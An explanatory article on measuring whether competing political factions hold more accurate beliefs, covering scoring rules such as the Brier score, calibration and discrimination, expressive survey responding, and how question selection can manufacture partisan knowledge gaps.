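# Comparing the accuracy of competing political worldviews

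## What does it mean for a worldview to be accurate?

Political scientists and psychologists who study competing political worldviews are, in part, trying to find out whether people on one side hold truer beliefs than people on another. These include beliefs about how many people are out of work, whether crime is rising, what a tax cut does to growth, and who will win the next election. Researchers have studied them using surveys of factual knowledge, experiments in which people judge news stories or evidence, and records of predictions. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the sides are usually Democrats and Republicans, or liberals and conservatives.

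A faction is a group of people who belong to the same party or fall within the same range of the left–right scale, though studies define these groups differently. Factions disagree about both what is good and what is true. Researchers can check only beliefs about what is true, so they first have to separate them from beliefs about what is good.

### World-models and values

A person's world-model is their beliefs about what is true, what causes what, and what will happen, each held with some degree of confidence. Their values are the standards they use to judge outcomes as good or bad. A worldview is the world-model and the values together. Calling a worldview accurate means that its world-model is accurate, because a preference for equality over growth is not a claim that outcomes could confirm or contradict.

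Two people can share a world-model and still disagree about raising the minimum wage because their values differ. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives the US Congress nonpartisan economic estimates, has an online tool called *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*. Its default case is a bill that would raise the federal minimum to $17 an hour by July 2029. According to SHRM, the human-resources association, CBO's average estimate was that about 700,000 workers would lose their jobs, while some 400,000 would rise out of poverty. Of two people who accept both numbers, one might think the fall in poverty justifies the job losses, while the other might think a law that puts people out of work wrongs them, whatever it does for others.

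Two people who both care most about the incomes of the low-paid may also vote on opposite sides, because one expects the law to eliminate hardly any jobs and the other expects it to eliminate millions. Two others may both support the law but disagree about everything it would do. A person's position on the policy is therefore poor evidence, on its own, about their world-model.

Confidence matters as much as the best guess. CBO's median estimate was a loss of 500,000 jobs, but its average estimate was higher because, as the agency's director explained, there was a significant possibility of a very large loss. Someone who shares the median estimate but sees no such possibility has a different world-model from CBO's, and a survey that asked only for a best guess would not detect the difference.

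In a survey of labour economists, who ought to have well-developed world-models of the minimum wage, opinions on raising it were much more closely related to values than to estimates of job losses. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports the survey, which was conducted in 1996 at 40 leading American research universities and answered by 65 economists, 39% of those approached. The median respondent expected a 10% rise in the minimum wage to cut teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the answers ran from no effect to a 3% cut. Opinions on raising the minimum wage covered almost the whole scale from strong opposition to strong support. Differences in estimated job losses accounted for 2.5% of the variation in those opinions, an amount that chance alone could easily produce. An index of the economists' values (on redistribution,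 on equity against efficiency, and on social against individual responsibility) accounted for 50.7%, and adding the job estimates to the index explained no more of the variation.

That result concerns one policy and comes from a small sample, and teenage employment is only one of the things a minimum wage might affect. On affirmative action, the same economists' factual estimates did matter. Their estimates of how much of the pay gap between men and women discrimination explains accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their policy opinions, and the link remained when Fuchs and colleagues took values into account.

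In *How morality and efficiency shape public support for minimum wages*, Lennon, Teltser and colleagues (2023) described two labour markets to 2,219 American adults, one with a minimum wage and one without, and stipulated unemployment figures for each. Respondents chose between the two systems four times, as the number of jobs lost to the minimum wage rose. About 42% chose the minimum wage every time and 27% never chose it. Republicans were 14.5 percentage points less likely than Democrats to choose it, but members of the two parties hardly differed in how much extra unemployment they would accept. Because everyone was given the same figures, disagreement about jobs cannot easily explain the party gap in support. The gap may still partly reflect beliefs that the experiment left open, such as those about prices or poverty, and some respondents may not have believed the figures.

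Fuchs and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the distinction between facts and values. Someone might report caring little about equality only because they think redistribution does great economic damage. What the survey records as a value would then partly reflect a factual estimate. The researchers were not persuaded by this objection, but they admitted that a decisive test was hard to devise. Experiments on pay suggest that factual beliefs can influence values. In *Income inequality depresses support for higher minimum wages* (2025), higher inequality lowered support for raising the minimum wage across eight experiments with 7,286 participants. The proposed explanation is that people take what workers do earn as a guide to what they should earn. A claim about job losses can still be scored for accuracy, but this influence is a reason to be careful about what the score leaves out.

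### Scoring a stated belief

A scoring rule takes the probability a person gave to a claim and whether the claim turned out to be true, and converts them into a number. The best-known rule comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier worried about forecasters who gamed their scores. Brier (1950) complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they thought.

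The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim counts as 0. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to a claim scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false. Someone who is always certain and right scores 0, someone who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Some studies still use it, which doubles every number.) The score works for claims about the past, such as "violent crime fell last year", as well as for forecasts, such as "violent crime will fall next year", provided the person states a degree of confidence.

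Why does this reward honesty? Let p be the probability that a person really believes and q the probability that the person states. With chance p the claim is true and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with chance 1 − p it is false and the penalty is q². The score that the person should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, so the speaker cannot change it. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A person who believes 70% and says 70% expects a penalty of 0.21; the same person saying 90% expects 0.25. Squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were the gap itself, someone who believed 70% would expect 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so every moderately confident person would have a reason to claim certainty.

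A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting the probabilities they believe, and as strictly proper if they expect any other report to score worse. This encourages honesty only in people who want a good score, and a respondent who would rather show support for a party can ignore it.

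The same algebra also applies if p is the frequency with which claims of some kind turn out true, rather than someone's belief. Then (q − p)² is the penalty for being wrong about that frequency, and p(1 − p) is the penalty for not knowing which of the claims will be true. A person who honestly reports a belief based on a bad world-model still incurs the first penalty in full.

The logarithmic score is the main alternative to the Brier score. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to whatever turned out to be true, so being 80% sure of a true claim gets a penalty of 0.22, and being 80% sure of a false one gets 1.61. This score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Someone who was 99% sure of a falsehood gets a penalty of 4.61, and someone who was 100% sure gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset.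 Their Brier penalties would be only 0.98 and 1.

### Calibration and discrimination

An overall score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the things to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% probability turn out true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. A forecaster can be better at one than the other. In 85 rain forecasts tabulated by Brier, the forecasters distinguished wet periods from dry ones quite well but were far too confident when they gave rain a high probability. It rained 7% of the time when they gave it a probability below 20%, and only half the time when they gave it 80% or more.

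Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to the same ten predictions about next year's economy, six of which come true. Forecaster A gives every prediction 80%, and B gives every prediction 60%. C gives 90% to six of the predictions, five of which come true, and 20% to the other four, one of which comes true.

| | Share wrong, reading anything over 50% as "yes" | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
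|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 0.162 | 0.51 | 0.0037 | 0.0817 |

A and B tie in the first column because both would have answered "yes" ten times. A survey that records only yes or no can't show that A is overconfident and B is not. B is perfectly calibrated, because B said 60% and 60% came true, but B has no idea which six. C's probabilities are a little off, but C is by far the best informed of the three.

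The last two columns come from a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

To apply the decomposition to C, we can group the predictions by the probability C gave them. In the 90% group, five out of six came true, or 83.3%; in the 20% group, one out of four did, or 25%. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability C gave and the frequency in each group, weighted by group size. For C, it is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.833)² + 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.25)² = 0.0037. Discrimination, which Murphy called "resolution", is the average squared gap between the group frequencies and the overall frequency of 60%, weighted the same way. It is 0.6 × (0.833 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.6)² = 0.0817. Uncertainty depends only on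 the events. It is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the score of someone who knew only the overall frequency. Calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 0.0037 − 0.0817 + 0.24 = 0.162, which matches C's score.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains what the two terms mean. If C had said 83.3% and 25% instead of 90% and 20%, C's score would have been 0.1583. Calibration error is the 0.0037 that C's slightly wrong numbers added to the score. Discrimination is the 0.0817 by which the corrected numbers improve on forecasting 60% every time.

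Calling a forecaster "well-calibrated" is thus weaker praise than it sounds. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give a starker example, in which it rains on every odd day and no even day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is badly calibrated, because the true frequencies are 100% and 0%, but scores 0.0625. The second forecaster is more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart also recall a 1998 result that some procedures guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of weather. They recommend testing experts by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

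A political worldview can also be calibrated without being informative. A commentator who gives each party an even chance in every closely fought election, and gives every proposed reform the success rate of past reforms, may be calibrated without ever indicating which party will win or which reforms will work. This commentator avoids overconfidence, which misleads people who take the stated numbers at face value, but overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination, the inability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Zhu and Ebert, who work on the verification of weather forecasts, note that a statistician can always correct calibration afterwards by replacing each stated probability with the frequency at which such forecasts came true, while no such correction improves discrimination. A listener can learn that a boastful friend's "certain" means "four times in five", but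 can't work out from a commentator's identical forecasts which outcomes are more likely.

Forecasts of solar flares, a subject without partisans, show how calibration and discrimination trade off in practice. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four sets of daily forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated, with an error of 0.007, but they separated flare days from quiet days worse than any of the others, with a discrimination of 0.035. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts had better discrimination, at 0.052, but a larger calibration error, at 0.034. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.184 to Dublin's 0.193. But they came last on the logarithmic score, by an infinite margin, because at least once they gave zero probability to an outcome that then happened.

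Two proper scoring rules can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders without either ranking being a miscalculation. This can happen even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a forecaster whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper rule, but it constructs two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose ranking for informativeness changes with the rule. Choosing a rule is partly a judgement about which errors are worst. The choice does not affect the ranking when one forecaster is better under every rule, as the American agency NOAA's solar flare forecasts were when compared with the Korean ones.

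Rain forecasts always concern the same event, but a political question can be worded around either outcome. "Will unemployment fall?" and "Will unemployment hold steady or rise?" are the same question, and no rule determines which wording to use. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, faced this problem with several hundred geopolitical questions from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. They point out that Murphy's terms change with the choice of which outcome counts as the event. If the wording of B's four failed predictions were reversed, for example, B's 60% on each would become 40%, and all ten statements would be true. B's Brier score would still be 0.24, but all of it would now be calibration error, because every statement came true at both 60% and 40%. Nobody who knew the answers would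 deliberately reword a questionnaire that way, but milder accidents of wording also shift the split between the terms, as does the width of the bands into which an analyst sorts the probabilities. Merkle and Hartman's remedy for the wording problem is to average the terms over many ways of labelling the outcomes. A finding that one faction is "better calibrated" can therefore depend on how the questions were worded, although the overall Brier score does not.

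### Averages and individuals

Each score describes one person's answers. A difference between factions is a difference between their members' average scores, and people easily read too much into it.

Researchers often express the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose that accuracy has a bell-shaped distribution in each of two factions, with the same spread, and that the averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. If one member of each faction is chosen at random, the member of the more accurate faction will be the more accurate of the two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. Around 42% of the less accurate faction will be more accurate than the average member of the other. With 2,000 respondents on each side, the difference would be more than six times its standard error, so statisticians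 would not doubt that it existed, but a voter could learn almost nothing from it about whether to believe a particular neighbour. Even with a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of social science, the 56% rises only to 71%.

Small differences in average accuracy have larger effects at the extremes. In the same example, people two standard deviations above the less accurate faction's average are about 1.6 times as common in the more accurate faction. This alone may make a comparison of each side's best forecasters look more lopsided than a comparison of ordinary members.

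"The accuracy of a faction" can also mean either the average accuracy of its members or the accuracy of their average belief, and the two can differ. Suppose half of a faction gives 90% to a claim, the other half gives it 50%, and the claim is true. The members' Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The faction's average belief is 70%, which scores 0.09. Under the Brier score, the average belief always does at least as well as the members do on average, and its advantage grows with the disagreement among them. A faction with more internal disagreement than another might therefore have less accurate members but a more accurate average belief. The members' scores matter for deciding which acquaintances to trust, while the score of the average belief matters for deciding whether a faction's central opinion is a good guide.

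### What a comparison has to supply

Comparing the accuracy of two factions' world-models requires a scoring rule, which researchers should state before seeing the results because the ranking may depend on it. It also requires settled questions, meaning questions whose answers both sides accept, or agreed in advance to accept from a named source. Otherwise the losing faction can object, sometimes with reason, that the researchers treated the other faction's beliefs as the correct answers.

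A score also measures performance only on the questions in the set, and ten questions are far too few to separate C's skill from luck. It is also easy to choose true claims that one faction likes to repeat and the other would rather not hear, and a list of such claims will determine the winner in advance.

The last requirement is a record of what members of each faction believe, if possible with the probability they assign to each belief. Most political surveys collect cruder data. Respondents choose from fixed answers and lose nothing by choosing wrongly. Applying a scoring rule to those answers measures how accurate people's beliefs are only to the extent that they answered sincerely.

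## Do survey answers show what partisans believe?

People's answers to political surveys are sometimes more partisan than their underlying perceptions. Political scientists call this expressive responding. Matthew Graham's *Partisan Expressive Responding* (2026) illustrates it with an imaginary Republican named Roy, who takes a survey while Joe Biden is president. Roy thinks Biden has done a poor job, but he also has reason to think the economy is doing fairly well, since his sister easily found work after a layoff. When asked about unemployment, he says it is going up.

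### Lies, inferences and guesses

Roy may know that unemployment is low but say otherwise because he wants the poll to show that Republicans disapprove of Biden, or because he enjoys giving an answer that suits his party. Researchers call this misreporting, or "partisan cheerleading".

Roy may instead remember no figure and work out an answer on the spot. Because he dislikes Biden, he thinks of the president's failures but not of his own sister's new job. He believes his answer when he gives it, though a more even-handed search of his memory would have led him to a different one. This is called congenial inference. Or he may know nothing relevant and pick the answer that favours his side because he is expected to answer.

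These cases call for different corrections. A lie shows Roy's loyalties but nothing about his world-model, while a guess should count as ignorance. Congenial inference is harder to classify because the same bias may affect how Roy votes. If it does, his survey answer fairly records the belief he acts on, and correcting it would remove a real belief from the data.

### The inauguration photographs

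The clearest evidence that some partisans lie in surveys comes from a question anyone could answer correctly by looking at two photographs. In January 2017 the White House claimed that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults using photographs of Trump's crowd and Barack Obama's visibly larger crowd in 2009. They asked half the sample, "Which photo has more people?" Among Trump voters, 15% chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who had not voted. By party, about 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats chose it.

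The other half had to say which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of nonvoters. A Trump voter who had never seen the pictures could sincerely reason that the better president must have drawn the bigger crowd, so those errors include inferences and guesses as well as lies. Most survey questions about politics resemble this one more than the question about which photograph had more people.

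Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the experiment more than two years after the inauguration and found a weaker version of the same pattern. According to Dolan (2024), in *Expressive responding*, strong Republicans among the 1,018 participants were more likely to choose the wrong photograph than people who only leaned Republican. The design can't show which party lies more, since the false answer flattered only Trump. It also can't set an upper limit on lying, since some of the 85% of Trump voters who didn't choose the wrong photograph might still have slanted an answer about unemployment.

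### Other tests of sincerity

Few political questions have answers that plain, so researchers usually try to change people's reasons for answering and see whether the partisan gap shrinks. Most often, they pay a randomly chosen group for correct answers. *Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman 2022) reviews the early experiments. In two that Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, payment cut the gap from 11.8% to 5.3% of the answer scale in the first and from 14.5% to 5.8% in the second. When the researchers also paid for "don't know" in the second experiment and counted it as a neutral answer, the gap fell to 2.8%.

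If paying partisans for correct answers narrows the gap between them, something other than their best judgement had influenced their unpaid answers. The narrowing doesn't show whether they had been lying or inferring whatever answer suited their party. Payment may stop people from lying, but it may also lead them to think harder, search online, or name the answer they expect the researcher to accept. A smaller gap also need not mean more accurate answers. In a supplementary analysis, Bullock and colleagues found that payment had not improved accuracy.

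Some researchers ask respondents to answer honestly, or to pledge that they will. Respondents then get no reward for looking things up and no hint that the researcher has a preferred answer. But they can easily ignore the request, so if the partisan gap stays the same, the answers may have been sincere or the request may have been too weak.

Another method assumes that people use one question to answer another, so it asks both. A diner who hated the food may call the service terrible if the questionnaire asks only about service, but may rate the service more fairly after a chance to rate the food. Similarly, partisans are less inclined to call a congenial opinion a "fact" once they have been able to say that they agree with it. This method doesn't change the motives behind congenial inference, so a change in answers points to misreporting. But the extra question may also bring new considerations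 to mind or clarify what the researcher meant by the original one.

List experiments hide individual answers by asking respondents only how many statements on a list are true for them, not which ones. A random half of respondents see one extra statement, the sensitive one. If that half count 2.3 true statements on average and the other half count 2.0, about 30% of people endorse the sensitive statement. Anonymity removes the pressure of an audience, but respondents can still take private pleasure in siding with their party, and the other statements on the list can influence their answers.

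Researchers can detect some false survey answers directly by checking them against public records. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Shino, Smith and Uribe checked what registered voters in Florida said about their usual method of voting against the state's records. A sizeable proportion of the Republicans who usually voted by mail claimed that they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, though this is less likely for people who had voted the same way in every recent election. Researchers can use this method to verify what people did, but not what they think about subjects such as inflation, because no public record of that exists.

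### How much of the gap disappears

Graham collected the original data from 44 American studies that used these techniques, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. He placed each answer on a scale running from the most Democratic option to the most Republican. Without any treatment, the average Democrat and the average Republican were about 19% of the scale apart. Treatments designed to reduce expressive responding narrowed the gap to about 14%, a reduction of roughly a quarter. Payment reduced the gap by about a third. Honesty requests, and questions that let people say what they wanted to say, had much smaller effects, and list experiments had no effect that Graham could detect.

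He also compared the parties' average answers across the 242 questions. The correlation between them was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it, where 1 would mean that one party's average perfectly predicted the other's. Democrats and Republicans evidently share many beliefs about the country, even on questions that researchers chose because they suspected partisan bias, though some of those shared beliefs may be wrong.

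The true share of expressive responding could be larger than a quarter, because some treatments are weak, or smaller, because payment can change answers for reasons unrelated to sincerity. The average reduction in the partisan gap also doesn't show whether Democrats, Republicans or both moderated their answers. It therefore can't be used to check whether one side exaggerates more than the other, which may make that side look worse informed in an ordinary survey than it is.

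Both leading explanations, lying and congenial inference, imply that strong partisans respond expressively more than weak ones, and educated people more than the less educated, who may not know which answer helps their party. Graham found no good evidence of either pattern. The treatments removed 17% of the gap among people who leaned towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. In absolute terms, the effects were, if anything, slightly smaller among the educated. That conflicts with the photograph experiment, where Malka and Adelman report a gap between Trump and Clinton voters of 25 percentage points among the college-educated and 9 among everyone else. One question asked at the height of a controversy is weaker evidence about partisans in general than dozens of studies, but the conflict suggests that who exaggerates may depend on the subject.

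The evidence for expressive responding was strongest on subjects like the economy, guns and immigration, and weakest on COVID-19. Most of the studies covered a single subject and used a single technique, so it is hard to tell whether these differences come from the subjects or the techniques.

### Certainty and guessing

Asking people how sure they are of their answers only partly reveals which wrong answers are guesses. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) asked the same people the same questions twice, in surveys on subjects that included government budgets, science and the pandemic. People who were 100% certain of a correct answer the first time gave it an average probability of about 95% the second time, while those who were 100% certain of a false answer gave it only about 75%.

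People who were certain of nonpolitical errors, such as that electrons are larger than atoms, wavered about as much. Graham concludes that most confident errors are "miseducated guesses": people draw a mistaken inference from something they do believe, such as that the media are always making up stories about Trump, and briefly feel sure of that inference. Less confident people's errors are closer to random guesses.

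Someone who thinks a false claim is 75% likely to be true is still wrong, and the wavering does not show that the original answer was a lie. But their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.56 rather than the 1 they would get for being certain. A single survey can therefore make a faction's world-model look much less accurate than it would if researchers asked again and averaged each person's answers.

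Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, tested how much survey design encourages guessing. In 2017 they gave online respondents different versions of nine questions on subjects such as Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming. The partisan gap in the table is how many percentage points more likely people were to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their party.

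| Version of the questions | Partisan gap |
|---|---|
| No "don't know" option; background information; a line saying that some people believe the false answer | 35 |
| The same, without the line about what some people believe | 38 |
| "Don't know" offered and guessing discouraged; background information kept | 21 |
| "Don't know" offered and guessing discouraged; no background information | 22 |
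| Ratings from 0 ("definitely false") to 10 ("definitely true"), with credit only for complete confidence in the truth | about 10 |

The partisan gap shrank most when respondents could say "don't know" and the survey discouraged guessing. The share of correct answers fell by about 17 percentage points among people whose party the truth favored, but hardly changed among people whose party it didn't. Many in the first group had apparently been right only because the answer that suited their party happened to be true. This supports the researchers' view that guesses by uninformed people inflate the gap more than lies by informed people do, because someone who wants to cheer for a party has little reason to answer "don't know."

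A question's wording can also push guesses in one direction. In a 2012 survey of about 2,000 people, Shen and colleagues asked how unemployment had changed since the 2010 midterm elections. The partisan gap in correct answers was about 4 percentage points when the question mentioned that Republicans had regained control of Congress in those elections, and about 20 points when it mentioned that Democrats had kept the Senate.

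The smaller gap under confidence scoring is less persuasive, because the rule is so strict that few people can pass it. In a later survey, Shen and colleagues asked about the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health-insurance law. On one question, confidence scoring cut the share of correct answers from 27% to 2% among people for whom the truth was congenial, and from 18% to zero among the rest. The gap fell from 9 points to 2, but almost no one still counted as correct. Across all four questions in that survey, the gap was already small and did not shrink. Confidence scoring gives no credit for being 90% sure of the truth, so it discards much of the information needed to compare world-models.

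### The case for sincere error

Malka and Adelman think researchers have made too much of insincerity. They point out that the early payment experiments mostly used questions on which the parties were only mildly divided. Peterson and Iyengar later paid for answers on fiercely disputed matters, such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. The partisan gaps were mostly between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment removed about a third, a smaller proportion than in several of the early experiments. Still, a third of a 40-point gap is about 13 points, which is not negligible. Peterson and Iyengar's questions about COVID-19 are better evidence for sincerity, because payment did not reduce those gaps.

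People's behaviour during the pandemic points the same way. In April 2020, Allcott and colleagues asked Americans to predict the number of confirmed cases. Republicans predicted fewer than Democrats, whether or not they stood to earn money for accuracy, and location data from mobile phones showed less social distancing in Republican-voting counties. Someone who was only pretending to think the danger slight would have had good reason to keep away from crowds. (Payment did greatly reduce the gap in predictions of how the public would rate Trump's handling of the pandemic.)

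People may be especially likely to make sincere errors about unfamiliar claims, because they have little besides their politics to judge them by. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) asked 1,344 American liberals and conservatives to assess politically sensitive statements. Rewards for accuracy did little to weaken partisan belief in the statements.

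Malka and Adelman also argue that people who do lie in surveys will probably vote and act on the loyalties that made them lie, so their private knowledge makes little difference to politics. That may well be true, but it is a claim about behavior rather than belief. If a Trump voter knows which crowd was larger, a comparison of accuracy should count his belief as accurate, however he votes.

After Trump returned to office, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. The reversal suited both parties so well that it looked like cheerleading. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that Graham ran in April and May 2025 with more than 2,800 Americans. They predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, so nobody could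 look up the answers. A randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and by 0.38 with it, and chance could easily explain a drop that small.

The people who could win money spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, so the offer made them try harder. But it hardly changed the reasons they wrote down, and Republicans and Democrats still disagreed. Graham concludes that the partisan gap was mostly genuine, though he can't rule out a small amount of exaggeration. The gap was also smaller than the headlines implied. If answers follow a bell-shaped curve, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations means a randomly chosen Republican was more optimistic than a randomly chosen Democrat about 62% of the time.

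### How to ask

Surveys that compare factions should ask for probabilities, though people need a little practice at stating them. Graham's surveys used a 60-to-90-second exercise in which respondents judged how certain an imaginary person should be about the price of gas. The exercise made measured misperceptions about 40% more stable from one survey to the next.

Surveys should still offer a "don't know" option, because a person who says 50% may have studied a close race carefully or may have no idea. Researchers have to decide in advance how to score "don't know" answers. If they leave them out, a faction can improve its average by skipping the hard questions. Counting each one as 50%, with a Brier penalty of 0.25, prevents that.

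Rewards should follow a proper scoring rule, so that people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Suppose each question pays $2, minus $2 times the Brier penalty. A partisan who is 90% sure of an unwelcome fact but reports only 10% can expect to lose $1.28 by lying. Someone who believes 70% and reports 80% can expect to lose only 2 cents. Such payments therefore discourage large lies much more than mild exaggeration. Even with an incentive to tell the truth, people often misreport their beliefs, according to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021).

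It therefore makes sense to pay only a random half of each faction. The difference between the two halves gives an estimate of how much each side's answers depend on the incentive, which a single figure for the partisan gap cannot provide. The questions should also name the source that will settle them, such as the official unemployment rate, and where possible be about figures that nobody has published yet.

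## Who knows more facts, and who chose the questions?

Even if everyone answers sincerely, the choice of questions can determine which faction looks better informed. In 2010, two American researchers announced a large gap between left and right. They withdrew the finding a year later, after changing the questions.

### Eight questions about economics

Zeljka Buturovic was a researcher at the polling firm Zogby, and Daniel Klein is a libertarian economist at George Mason University. In *Economic Enlightenment in Relation to College-going, Ideology, and Other Variables* (2010), they analysed the answers of 4,835 American adults to a Zogby survey from December 2008. Respondents read statements such as "Restrictions on housing development make housing less affordable" and said whether they agreed or disagreed, strongly or somewhat, or were not sure. Buturovic and Klein counted an answer as wrong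 only if they thought basic economics plainly ruled it out. Disagreeing with the housing statement counted as an error, while "not sure" never did.

They treated four of the other seven statements as true: that licensing professionals raises the price of their services, that the standard of living is higher than it was 30 years ago, that rent control leads to housing shortages, and that minimum wage laws raise unemployment. They treated three as false: that the company with the largest market share is a monopoly, that free trade leads to unemployment, and that Third World workers at American companies are exploited.

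| Self-described ideology | Respondents | Average wrong answers out of 8 | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 540 | 1.30 | 16% |
| Libertarian | 369 | 1.38 | 17% |
| Conservative | 1,423 | 1.67 | 21% |
| Moderate | 1,086 | 3.67 | 46% |
| Liberal | 742 | 4.69 | 59% |
| Progressive or very liberal | 577 | 5.26 | 66% |

Klein published the averages in the *Wall Street Journal*, and Crisis Magazine's *Progressives, conservatives, and libertarians were given a basic economics quiz…* quotes them. The group sizes come from the study's table, which a reader posted under election analyst Nate Silver's critique, *Are You Smarter Than Daniel Klein?* (RealClearMarkets, 2010).

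The two ends of the scale differed by almost four questions out of eight. Judging by the standard errors in the table, that is roughly two and a half standard deviations, about three times what social scientists usually call a large difference. According to figures quoted in *Progressive's views on supply restrictions* (2010), 79% of progressives gave the answer counted as wrong on rent control, 67% on housing restrictions, and 51% on licensing.

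People who had gone to college scored barely higher than people who had not, which should have raised doubts about what the test measured. The result may only mean that most students learn little economics, but it is odd for a knowledge test on which political groups differ so widely.

### Disputed answers

Silver had a low opinion of the sample. John McCain led Barack Obama by 49% to 43% among the respondents, although Obama had just won the election, and only 39% of the respondents were women. An unbalanced sample is a poor guide to what Americans as a whole believe. The imbalance matters less when comparing ideological groups that each have hundreds of members, unless different sorts of people volunteer from the left and the right.

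The choice of statements was a more serious problem. The survey contained 16 in the same format, and Buturovic and Klein used eight. They said they left out those that were too vague, too narrowly factual or too arguable, but Silver thought several of those they kept were no better. He wrote on RealClearMarkets that economists were about evenly split on the minimum wage.

Hill (2010), in *The Unenlightening "Economic Enlightenment in Relation to College-going, Ideology and Other Variables"*, examined the disputed answers in detail. Where employers have the power to hold wages down, a minimum wage need not reduce employment, so someone who knew the research could reasonably "somewhat disagree" that it raises unemployment. At least a quarter of the labour economists whom Fuchs and colleagues surveyed in 1996 expected no loss of teenage jobs. Free trade puts some people out of work in industries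 that compete with imports. Buturovic and Klein said that they meant overall unemployment, but they left this out of the statement, and Hill cites a simulation of tariff cuts in which even overall unemployment rose. Whether a worker is exploited depends on an ethical judgement, so the answer reflects values as much as beliefs about how the world works.

These objections cover only three of the eight statements, and the left might still have done badly on the other five. Hill's last argument is that people who know no economics might assume that policies they like have good effects and policies they dislike have bad ones. A libertarian guessing this way dislikes rent control and so agrees that it leads to shortages, while a progressive likes it and disagrees. Hill found that on seven of the eight statements, this rule of thumb gives the libertarian the answer marked correct and the progressive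 the one marked wrong, so there could be a large gap even if neither side knew any economics.

### How the choice of questions creates a gap

A question is uncongenial to a side if its true answer favours the other side. Suppose left and right are equally well informed and equally partisan, so that each wrongly answers 40% of the questions uncongenial to it and 20% of the others. On eight questions uncongenial only to the left, the left averages 3.2 errors (8 × 0.4) and the right averages 1.6 (8 × 0.2), so the left looks twice as ignorant. If four of the eight questions are uncongenial to the left and the other four to the right, both sides average 2.4 errors (4 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2).

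More generally, let u be the error rate on uncongenial questions and c the error rate on the others. If a share s of n questions is uncongenial to the left and the rest are uncongenial to the right, then

left's errors − right's errors = n(u − c)(2s − 1).

The gap is zero if the questions are evenly divided, or if people do equally well on both kinds. It doesn't depend on the number of respondents, so surveying ten times as many people would only measure the same misleading gap more precisely. Asking 80 questions with the same slant would turn 3.2 against 1.6 into 32 against 16.

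The formula can also reproduce the extremes of the 2010 result without assuming any difference between the sides. If people at both ends of the political scale got 66% of uncongenial questions wrong and 16% of the others, then on eight questions uncongenial to the left, the left would average about 5.3 wrong answers and the right about 1.3. The 2010 survey could not show whether people on the right do that badly on uncongenial questions, because it asked them none.

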